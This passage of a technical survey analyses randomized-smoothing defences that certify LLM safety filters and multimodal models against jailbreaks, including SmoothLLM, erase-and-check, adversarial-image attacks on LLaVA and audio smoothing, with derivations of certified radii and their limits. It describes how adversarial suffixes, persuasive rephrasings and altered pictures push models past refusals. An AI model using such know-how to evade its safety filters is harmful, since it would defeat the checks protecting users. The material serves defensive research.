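Masking makes the calculation simpler but gives a lower bound. In the example, the original prompt produces "bomb" with probability 0.7 and a mask with probability 0.3, while the altered prompt produces "cake" or a mask. The worst-case filter flags "bomb" first, because "bomb" never appears after the attack and flagging it doesn't help catch the altered prompt. If p_A is 0.9, the remaining 0.2 has to come from masks, so the bound is 0.2. Even if p_A is 1, the bound is only 0.3.

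When the attacker changes d tokens, the original and the altered prompt can produce the same noisy copy only if the noise masks all d of them, which happens with probability βᵈ. The bound is therefore

p_A − (1 − βᵈ),

and it can never exceed βᵈ. At β = 0.25, this ceiling is 0.25 for one token, 0.0625 for two and 0.016 for three. A majority vote can't certify even one changed token unless the noise masks at least half of the prompt.

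Random replacement has no such ceiling in principle. If the filter flags every possible noisy copy of the original prompt, it also flags every copy of the altered one. But the advantage depends on the chance that noise turns the original word into the attacker's word or into a third word that both prompts share, and a large vocabulary divides that chance among so many words that each one is very unlikely. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise at the same p_A with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The radii were equal in 11 of 12 cases, and random replacement's radius was one token larger in the other.

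When an attacker replaces one token at β = 0.1, the noisy copies of the text before and after the attack overlap by only about 10%. For a slightly altered picture, the overlap is almost complete, so under Gaussian noise a p_A of 0.6 is enough for a positive radius by majority vote.

### The radii that Chen and colleagues certified

They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and four language models, each prompted to act as a safety filter. For every request they drew 1,000,000 noisy copies and computed a lower bound on p_A with 99% confidence. Before the filter read a copy, a second model tried to restore the damaged text, so the certificates cover the restorer and the filter together. The experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. The table shows the average number of replaced tokens they could certify when the attacker may change any part of the prompt and β is 0.1.

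| Filter | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A radius of two tokens is small, but these requests are short enough that a few replacements can make them harmless. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens in each request whose loss would remove the harmful meaning. They estimate that the correct label is certain to stay the same through only 2.12 replacements on average. A larger radius suggests that the filter flags too much. One average radius rose to 2.76 when GPT-4o replaced a diffusion language model as the restorer, because GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context after its harmful words are gone.

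With the Llama-3-8B filter and masking, stronger noise lowered the average radius from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 1.44 at 0.25 and 0.94 at 0.5. The ceiling βᵈ rises with β, but the noise also hides the words that the filter needs.

The average radii are higher for suffix attacks, at 6.41 with random replacement and 6.57 with masking for the Llama-3-8B filter at β = 0.25. In this set-up, the first ten tokens of the request receive no noise, and the attacker may not change them. The noise applies to the rest of the request and to 20 repetitions of a padding string after it. The radius counts only tokens replaced within that region, not insertions or deletions, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to any six tokens appended to any prompt. The radius is larger because the opening of the request, which often contains most of its meaning, stays unchanged.

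### A threshold of one copy in 21,700

All of these radii depend on a very low threshold, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The smoothed filter labels a prompt harmful if the base filter would flag as few as one in about 21,700 noisy copies.

The figure comes from a calibration on harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues took questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and drew 100,000 noisy copies of each. If the filter flags none of a question's copies, the 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of a flag is 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They set τ to this bound.

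With τ this low, the masking ceiling allows a useful radius. At β = 0.25, the ceiling is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for seven tokens, just above τ, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for eight, which is below it. At most seven replaced tokens can therefore be certified, however good the filter is. The average radius in the suffix setting is close to this limit at 6.57, as are the averages at other noise levels, with 3.87 out of 4 at β = 0.1 and 12.35 out of 14 at β = 0.5. These radii reflect the choice of β and τ more than the quality of the filter, although the filter has to be nearly perfect to reach them. To certify seven tokens at β = 0.25, it can miss at most six of the million noisy copies.

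Raising the threshold shrinks the radius quickly. Chen and colleagues recomputed the average for the Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o filters at β = 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (majority vote) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for masking follow from the formula, which sets a ceiling of 0.1 for a single token at β = 0.1, so no realistic filter can pass a threshold of 0.1 or more. Drawing 10,000 copies instead of a million lowers the averages at the lowest threshold to 1.39 and 1.37.

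The low threshold τ makes the filter slow to use as well as to certify. If an attack lowers the probability of a flag to τ, the defender must run the filter on 100,000 noisy copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. By comparison, erase-and-check needs 21 runs for a 20-token suffix.

The other drawback is false alarms. The bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ applies to one noisy copy of one calibration prompt, not to the share of harmless prompts that the system would block. A harmless prompt with one flagged copy in 10,000 is over the threshold, although the unsmoothed filter would almost certainly pass it. Chen and colleagues tried to keep such flags rare by instructing the filter to label anything unclear as safe. They observed no false alarms in the calibration, but they chose τ on those same prompts and did not test it on others, so, as they state, this is not an independent estimate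 of the false-alarm rate. The rate could be much higher for prompts about chemistry, medicine or computer security, where a filter is more likely to make mistakes.

A threshold this low brings smoothing close to erase-and-check, where one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Chen and colleagues treat erase-and-check as the limit of their suffix setting as β approaches 1. At β = 1, the noise erases everything after the fixed opening, and the certified radius is infinite. They warn that this radius is misleading, because adding a few words such as "Do not answer this" can make a harmful request reasonable.

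### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known smoothing defence for chatbots, offers a different kind of guarantee. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The defence is meant to stop suffixes of odd characters found by a search algorithm, which tend to fail when a few characters change.

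If r is the probability that one perturbed copy gets a harmless answer, the defence succeeds whenever at least half of the N copies do. The probability of this is the sum, over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of

C(N, t) · rᵗ · (1 − r)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With r = 0.8 and N = 10, it is 99.4%.

The formula is sound, but it needs a value for r. Robey and colleagues derive r from what they call a simplifying assumption, k-instability, which holds that the attack always fails once k or more characters of its suffix have changed. The value of r is then essentially the chance that random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix. For the average attack on Llama 2, with a prompt of 168 characters and a suffix of 95, changing 10% of the characters alters 16 of them, about nine in the suffix. The changes are therefore very likely to stop the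 attack if k is 2, but may not if k is 8. The attacker chooses the suffix, though, and need not choose one that fails after only a few changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack fails once enough of its characters are changed, using Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. In one of their fits for Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes. Attacks that rephrase the request persuasively held up better than gibberish suffixes, since a few wrong letters don't destroy their meaning. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes. It estimates ε from known attacks, so the result does not guarantee protection against new ones. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking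 Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and adds a second stage meant to preserve helpfulness.

In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM worked well against the suffixes it was built for, cutting the success rate of one standard attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. It also reduced some ordinary ability. With 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Against a persuasive rephrasing attack, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

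Chen and colleagues used a 20-token suffix and full knowledge of the defence to attack SmoothLLM, and the models still refused 62% to 68% of the requests. They consider this figure much too optimistic, because the randomness makes an attack harder to find but does not rule one out. They also computed the radius that SmoothLLM's character noise can certify, without assumptions about the attacker, when it protects a safety filter instead of a chatbot. The average was between 2.25 and 3.84 replaced characters, depending on the filter, and 5.26 characters in the suffix setting.

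## Randomized smoothing of the image or audio input

Smoothing with Gaussian noise can give a useful certified radius because a small change to an image barely alters the distribution of its noisy copies. Lecuyer and colleagues derived early certificates of this kind from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect published statistics. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius provable from p_A and σ alone, and later work on Gaussian smoothing mostly builds on their formula.

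### Deriving the certified radius

As with masks and random words, the proof looks for the worst filter that fits the measured p_A. Suppose a filter labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of a picture x "unsafe", and an attacker adds a change δ with ℓ2 norm r. The original picture produces a given noisy copy z with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²/2σ²). For the altered picture, the density is proportional to exp(−‖z − x − δ‖²/2σ²). Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio

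exp((2δ·(z − x) − r²) / 2σ²).

The only part of the ratio that varies from copy to copy is δ·(z − x), which measures how far the noise goes in the direction of the attacker's change δ. Sorting the noisy copies by this ratio therefore sorts them along one line, even though a picture may have 338,688 values.

The worst filter flags the copies with the lowest ratios until their total probability reaches p_A. Let t be the component of the noise along the attacker's direction. Before the attack, t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the worst filter flags every copy with t below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The attack moves the mean of t to r and changes nothing else. The share of copies below the same cut-off is then

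Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states this bound along with its mirror image, an upper limit with a plus sign in place of the minus. Both hold for any architecture and any picture. The smoothed decision stands as long as the lower bound exceeds the threshold τ, which means as long as

r < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Under a majority vote τ is one half, Φ⁻¹(½) is zero, and the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

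The worst-case filter is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. Such a filter could exist, so we can't prove a larger radius from p_A alone.

When there are more than two possible decisions, the radius also depends on p_B, the probability of the second most likely decision. The general formula is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) restate from Cohen and colleagues in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. If p_A is 0.6 and the remaining probability is spread across enough decisions that p_B is only 0.1, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ.

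### The algorithm, with one case worked through

In practice, the defender guesses the most common decision from a small batch of noisy copies, then uses a second batch to compute a lower bound on p_A. The defender puts this bound into the formula, or abstains if it is too low. The second batch has to be fresh because the decision may have won the first vote by luck, so its count there could overestimate p_A. A defender who wants to certify only one particular decision, such as a refusal, can skip the first batch.

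Suppose a model refuses a harmful request on 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of the accompanying picture, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The lower bound on p_A is 0.976, Φ⁻¹(0.976) is 1.98, and the certified radius is 0.99. If the defender knew that p_A was exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by about 15%.

The certificate guarantees only that most noisy copies still produce refusals, so at the edge of the certified radius, almost half might produce harmful answers. A defender who wants at least 95% of the copies to produce refusals can set τ to 0.95, which shrinks the radius to 0.5 × (1.98 − 1.64), or 0.17. A safety filter can instead flag a picture when as few as 1% of its copies look unsafe. If 990 of 1,000 copies look unsafe, the radius for the "unsafe" label then grows to 2.15, but the filter will also flag more harmless pictures.

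### Cleaning the picture before the model sees it

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Ordinary models perform poorly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. This is reasonable for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a language model with billions of parameters.

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed a way around this called denoised smoothing. They put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier and left the classifier unchanged. The proof still holds because it applies to any function that receives the noisy copies, including the denoiser and classifier combined. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the radius, but it can't make a certificate false.

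Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a diffusion model can replace a specially trained denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. The defender finds the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy picture to suit that step, and has the model predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction cleans the picture in a single pass. Running all the steps would take longer and accumulate errors.

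The cleaned picture equals the original plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. This added term can look like real detail, an effect Carlini and colleagues called hallucination. Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier to withstand it. For each training picture, they start from random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after cleaning, and train on the result.

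*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) presents a single network that learns to give a picture and its noisy versions similar internal vectors, so that it removes the noise and classifies the picture in one pass. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The first three rows come from the paper's comparison.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
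|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy pictures (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Trained denoiser, existing classifier (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier (2022) | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 test pictures, compared with 500 for Lei and colleagues, and have a standard error of between four and five percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran the 2022 method themselves. With an untouched classifier, it got 62% at radius 0.5 and 54% at 1.0. Training the classifier on cleaned pictures raised these figures to 68% and 59%, and their own method scores five or six points higher still. The figures for an untouched classifier are the relevant ones for a model that nobody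 can retrain.

The last row combines results from two models. The entries up to radius 1.5 come from a model with σ = 0.5, which classifies 79% of unaltered images correctly, and the entry at 2.0 comes from one with σ = 1, which classifies 68% correctly. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only 1.60 even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, so larger radii need more noise or many more copies.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each input. It proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. Without this condition, an attacker could alter the input slightly to change σ, and the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs would no longer be shifted versions of each other.

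Certification is slow even for classifiers. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per picture. Lei and colleagues found that the 2022 diffusion method took nearly four minutes per picture with 10,000 copies, and that a variant with several denoising steps and repeated votes took 52 minutes. The version of their own network in the table takes 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies, and a smaller one takes six seconds with 10,000.

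*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates the predictions on held-out data to give radii that are valid with high probability. This guarantee holds on average over inputs like the calibration data, so it is weaker than a separate guarantee for each picture, especially if an attacker can choose unusual pictures.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 3.0 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), its certified accuracy is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method propagates the noise through a linear approximation of the network. This certifies the real network only if the method also bounds the approximation error. Without that bound, its figures should not be ranked with those in the table.

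### From a generated answer to a vote

A multimodal language model answers the same question about each noisy copy of the picture, and the judge's label for each answer counts as one vote. Seferis and colleagues propose three kinds of judge, and what the certificate means depends on which one the defender uses.

When a judge labels answers harmful or harmless, the smoothed system returns a label rather than the original model's text. An operator who needs text can return one of the answers the judge labelled harmless.

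A certificate for a robot covers the command for one picture. A moving robot continually receives new pictures, and each needs its own certificate.

The judge compares each new answer with the stored ones and adds it to the group with the same meaning, or starts a new group if none matches. The system then returns an answer that represents the largest group.

This last procedure violates an assumption of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires independent answers to a fixed yes-or-no question. Here the groups depend on which answers came first. For example, "about ten people" may match "about twelve", and "about twelve" may match "about fourteen", while the first and the last do not match. To fix this, the defender could use two batches, as in the standard algorithm, choosing a representative answer from the first, then drawing the second and counting the answers that the judge marks as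 equivalent to it.

The language model may also sample its words, as chatbots usually do. The proof still holds, because the probability p_A can be taken over both the noise and the sampling.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let p be the true share of harmless answers among the noisy copies and q the share that the judge labels harmless. If the judge errs with probability ε in either direction, then q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and solving for p gives the correction that Seferis and colleagues propose:

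p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the worked case, the lower bound on q is 0.976. Correcting for a judge that errs 2% of the time raises the bound to 0.996 and the radius from 0.99 to 1.32. Some of the answers the judge flagged as harmful were presumably false alarms, and the correction removes them.

Using the corrected formula is risky because it requires the judge's exact error rate. Seferis and colleagues describe a judge whose error rate is at most ε, but the corrected radius rises with ε, so using an upper bound can overstate it. If the judge errs 1% of the time, the correct radius is 1.09, and using 2% to be cautious gives a radius that is too large. The uncorrected bound is safer because it holds for any ε below one half.

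To see how much the assumption of symmetric errors matters, let a be the probability that the judge passes a harmful answer and b the probability that it flags a harmless one. The same algebra gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b),

as long as a + b is below 1. The uncorrected bound is then safe exactly when b/a is at least (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.976 this ratio is about one fortieth. A judge that misses 20% of harmful answers would only have to flag 0.5% of harmless ones for the radius of 0.99 to hold. If it never flagged a harmless answer, the radius would fall to 0.94, and if it also missed 80% of harmful answers, to 0.59. So when nearly all noisy copies receive the same label, the symmetry assumption is much stronger than it needs to be, and only a very lenient judge does serious damage.

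The judge's error rates have to be right for the answers to the particular request, and a judge that is accurate on average can still fail on a whole topic. In the experiments by Seferis and colleagues, the judge reads the answer without the request and returns "True" if the answer is harmful. An answer such as "Yes, mix the two and heat them" could look harmless to it every time. If so, q is 1 whatever the model does, and p cannot be calculated from q.

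### How many noisy copies are enough

A language model takes far longer to write an answer than a classifier takes to label a picture, so the number of copies largely decides whether smoothing is practical. Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for how the radius shrinks with fewer copies. They approximate the lower bound on p_A as p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001, and combine it with a simple approximation of Φ⁻¹. The share of the ideal radius that n copies certify is then roughly

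1 − 1.64z/√n.

This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000, so the radius with 100 copies should be about 49% of the radius with 10,000.

The constant 1.64 is an average of an expression that Seferis and colleagues treat as almost constant when p_A is at least 0.7. The expression is about 2.5 at p_A = 0.7, 1.3 at 0.95 and 2.8 at 0.999. The normal approximation behind the rule also fails when p_A is close to 1 and n is small, because hardly any noisy copies disagree. Exact Clopper–Pearson bounds avoid both problems. The table shows the radii they give at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 for different shares of noisy copies that agree.

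| Noisy copies | 75% agree | 99% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| Share kept by 100 copies instead of 10,000 | 37% | 61% | 47% |

The rule's 49% is a fair summary for a set of requests on which the model is usually consistent. It is too optimistic for requests on which the model is inconsistent, where the certified radius is smallest.

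Losing half the radius is more than the "minimal loss" that Seferis and colleagues claim for using a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples. Certified accuracy at a given radius falls less, because many requests start with a larger radius and still exceed the given one after the reduction. Their theory limits the average loss from using 100 samples instead of 10,000 to about 30 percentage points, and they measured about 15.

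### Certifying refusals by LLaVA

In their main experiment, Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 and used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google, as the judge. The 40 harmful requests come from Qi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that an altered picture can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. One asks for step-by-step instructions for robbing a bank with a gun. The picture can be unrelated to the request. Seferis and colleagues drew up to 10,000 noisy copies of the picture, with σ = 0.5, and certified the label "harmless".

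On average, 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about 50% of the radius from 10,000. The rule predicts 56% and 49%. At 10,000 copies, the average radius was similar to that of image classifiers, according to Seferis and colleagues. They found that the rule also held with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, with a second model, Llama 3.2, and with pictures that matched the requests. Llama 3.2 refused more consistently, so its values of p_A were closer to 1.

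Of four requests plotted separately, one could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful answers. Changing n or σ is unlikely to help there, since the model has no reliable refusal to protect. Testing a few copies is enough to detect such a case and avoid running the full procedure.

On four A100 GPUs, processing up to about 50 noisy copies took 1.6 seconds, the same as a single ordinary answer, because the GPUs process the copies in parallel. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took 38. These times apply to a service with idle GPUs. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a busy service already fills its GPUs with requests from different users, so each noisy copy takes the place of another user's request. The operator also has to run the vote on every incoming request.

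These requests are an easy test in that their text alone shows they are harmful. A model could refuse all of them without looking at the picture, and then no change to the picture would affect its answers. At σ = 0.5 the copies are so grainy that the model may be relying almost entirely on the text. The results show that noise seldom disturbs a refusal based on text, but they are much weaker evidence about decisions that depend on the picture, such as recognising a weapon or reading a scan.

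In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) try to certify models' answers to multiple-choice questions about medical images such as X-rays and skin photographs. They adapt randomized smoothing by voting on the final answer and ignoring the reasoning before it. They report accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, but not certified accuracy. Under a standard gradient attack, adversarial training raised accuracy from about 25% to 84%. They say certification still takes too much computation for large models. Their test set has 17,662 questions, so using 10,000 noisy copies of each image would require about 177 million answers, each with its reasoning written out.

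### Classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP can classify pictures without a language model. It compares the vector of a picture with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Each list of captions is a fixed set of classes, so smoothing works without a judge. But users can write new captions at any time, and each new list creates a new classifier with its own p_A.

Jain and colleagues mention two extensions from 2024. Nirala and colleagues use incremental smoothing, which reuses the results for one classifier to certify a similar one with less sampling. PromptSmooth, by Hussein and colleagues, adapts a medical model's text prompt to noisy images without changing the model's weights. It serves the same purpose as a denoiser but needs much less computation for each noisy copy.

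Jain and colleagues consider such guarantees most natural for single components, such as the image encoder, and say that certifying the whole chain, up to the generated text, is still difficult. Certifying the judge's label avoids part of this difficulty, because the certificate covers the encoder, the language model and the decoding together.

### Smoothing sound

The same formula applies to sound waves and images, with σ as the standard deviation of the noise added to each audio sample, but the radius needs more careful interpretation for audio. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) argues that a radius alone does not specify what an audio certificate guarantees, and that researchers should report where they add the noise, how they set the volume, and how large the radius is compared with the signal.

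The same certified radius allows relatively louder changes to a quiet recording than to a loud one. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second with a typical amplitude of 0.05 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √160,000, or 20. Noise with σ = 0.05 is as loud as this speech. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius is 0.099, which is 0.5% of the recording's norm, or about 46 decibels below the speech. At half the volume, the same radius would be 1% of the norm, or 40 decibels below the speech.

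Many audio models first convert the sound wave into a spectrogram, a table of the energy at each frequency and moment. Adding noise to the spectrogram certifies robustness to changes in the spectrogram, and extending that guarantee to the wave requires a bound on how much the conversion can magnify a change. If the defender adds the noise to the wave instead, later steps such as filtering or volume adjustment need no such bound, because they are part of the function being smoothed.

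Speech recognition poses the same difficulty as chatbots because a transcript is a sequence of words that can vary in countless ways. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), Olivier and Raj had a recogniser transcribe several noisy copies of the audio, then combined the transcripts by voting on the words. They also used speech-enhancement software to remove noise from the audio, as a denoiser does for images. They showed that the defence resisted attacks, including attacks adapted to it, but did not give a certified radius for the transcript.

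Seferis and colleagues tested their method only on images, but with a judge it could also be applied to audio language models, for example to certify that a model keeps refusing a spoken request.

### Noise defences and scores without a certificate

Some defences use noise and voting but give no guarantee. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a multimodal model on a picture and nine noisy copies of it, with σ = 0.1. It converts the ten answers into vectors, splits these into two clusters, and returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger one. The paper describes the same procedure for audio but leaves testing it to future work.

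The attack on each model used one picture, altered in advance to make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The defence cut the attack's average success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. In a separate test on a subset of the requests, adding more noise lowered the success rate up to a point. The rate was 58.8% without the defence, 30.9% at σ = 0.1 and 25.8% at σ = 0.3.

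SmoothGuard's nine noisy copies are too few for a certificate at α = 0.001. Even if all nine agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.46, so the algorithm has to abstain. The clustering is also an obstacle because it always produces two groups, even from ten equivalent answers, and how it groups them depends on all ten at once. The results also don't show how well the defence works against an attacker who accounts for the noise when creating the image. SmoothGuard's advantage is that it needs only ten answers per request, and it may be better than no defence for an operator who can't generate hundreds.

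*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2025) is an attempt to measure robustness without running attacks. A diffusion model generates many variations of a picture, and each is given to the model under test with a prompt that tends to elicit abuse. A classifier rates the answers for toxicity. The score for each variation is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the difference between the probability that the answer is non-toxic and the probability that it is toxic, with negative values set to zero. The final score is the average over all variations and prompts.

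Their theorem treats this average as a certified radius: as the number of generated pictures goes to infinity, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 norm below the score can make the answer toxic. This can't be true of every model. A model could give a harmless answer to every picture except one at a distance of 0.01 from the original. The diffusion model would almost never generate exactly that picture, so the score would be 1.25, yet a change of length 0.01 would make the answer toxic. The theorem therefore needs an assumption that excludes such models. Smoothing doesn't need this assumption because its guarantee is for the average over noisy copies, which one bad picture barely affects.

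Some evidence supports using the score to compare models quickly. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.24, and an attack on their input pictures succeeded 42%, 50% and 58% of the time, so the attack succeeded less often on models with higher scores. But three models are few, and the pattern does not hold within LLaVA's results. Of four groups of portraits, pictures of men had the lowest score, yet the attack succeeded least often on them.

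Computing the score requires only ordinary queries, so it can also be done for models available only through a company's interface. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.25 with content blocking off and 1.25 at the strictest setting, and GPT-4V scored 1.21. Blocked requests counted as answers with no toxicity, so the high Gemini scores partly measure how often the service blocked them.

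## How the number of input values limits any certificate

The certified ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not depend on D, the number of values in the input, so a thumbnail and a large photograph with the same noise and the same vote get the same radius. But when D is large, nearly every input can be close to one that the classifier gets wrong, and no method can certify a radius that reaches past the nearest error. Also, if an attacker may change every value by a fixed amount, the ℓ2 length of the change grows with √D, so smoothing needs more noise to match it.

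### Why most points can be close to an error

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 solves the task perfectly and robustly. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

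The explanation is geometric. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around the north pole that makes up 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is 1.37 away from the cap, measured along the surface. In 500 dimensions, a cap of that share extends down to a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from an error.

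A cap is the most favourable arrangement of errors for the classifier, because no other error region of the same size is further, on average, from points on the sphere. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast regions grow when extended in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, whatever its architecture. Better accuracy raises this limit slowly. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises it from 0.10 to 0.23.

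The limit disappears only if the model makes no errors at all. One simple network learned a perfect solution when it had enough training data. After training on only a million points, the same kind of network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ but still had adversarial examples.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows that even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable. If inputs lie on a unit sphere and a class covers at most half of it, the other classes cover the rest, and an attacker only has to move an input into one of them. The points within 0.01 of a half-sphere make up 50.5% of the sphere in three dimensions, but more than 99.9% in 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image.

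They prove a similar result for images, whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to a class, the share of that class that it labels correctly and that is safe from changes of ℓ2 length ε is at most

U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible images. For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.03%. The formula doesn't contain D, but a random image has a typical length of √(D/3), which is 224 at this resolution, so a change of length 1 is relatively smaller in a larger image. By a related theorem, an attacker who may set any 1,000 of the 150,528 values freely can reach an error from 99.7% of such images. For ℓ∞ changes, the bound says almost nothing at realistic sizes, and Shafahi and colleagues found that it is nearly tight, so a better proof would not help much.

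The same effect exists for discrete inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider inputs whose n parts vary independently and a classifier with some fixed error rate, such as 1%. An attacker can turn almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong by changing on the order of √n parts. Ignoring constants, √n is about 6 tokens in a 35-token prompt (17%) and about 582 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image (0.17%). Real words and pixels are far from independent, so these figures only illustrate how √n becomes a smaller share of the input as n grows.

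*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks that find nearby errors whenever the error rate is not negligible. Even if these errors were hard to find, a certificate would have to account for them, because it must cover attackers with unlimited computing power. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to the networks themselves. It shows that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, though this doesn't establish the same for trained networks.

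### Why photographs may be an exception

These theorems are strong only for data spread fairly evenly through the input space. Photographs are not spread this way, because their neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, while an image with random pixel values looks like static.

The certified accuracies on ImageNet confirm this. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 40% of their test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 2. Under the formula above, this requires some class to be at least 4 × 10¹¹ times as dense somewhere as an even spread. With 150,528 input values, that is a very weak condition, because it would be met if each value varied over a range 0.02% narrower than the full one. At a radius of 12, the range would have to be about 0.6% narrower, so the formula rules out very little for real photographs.

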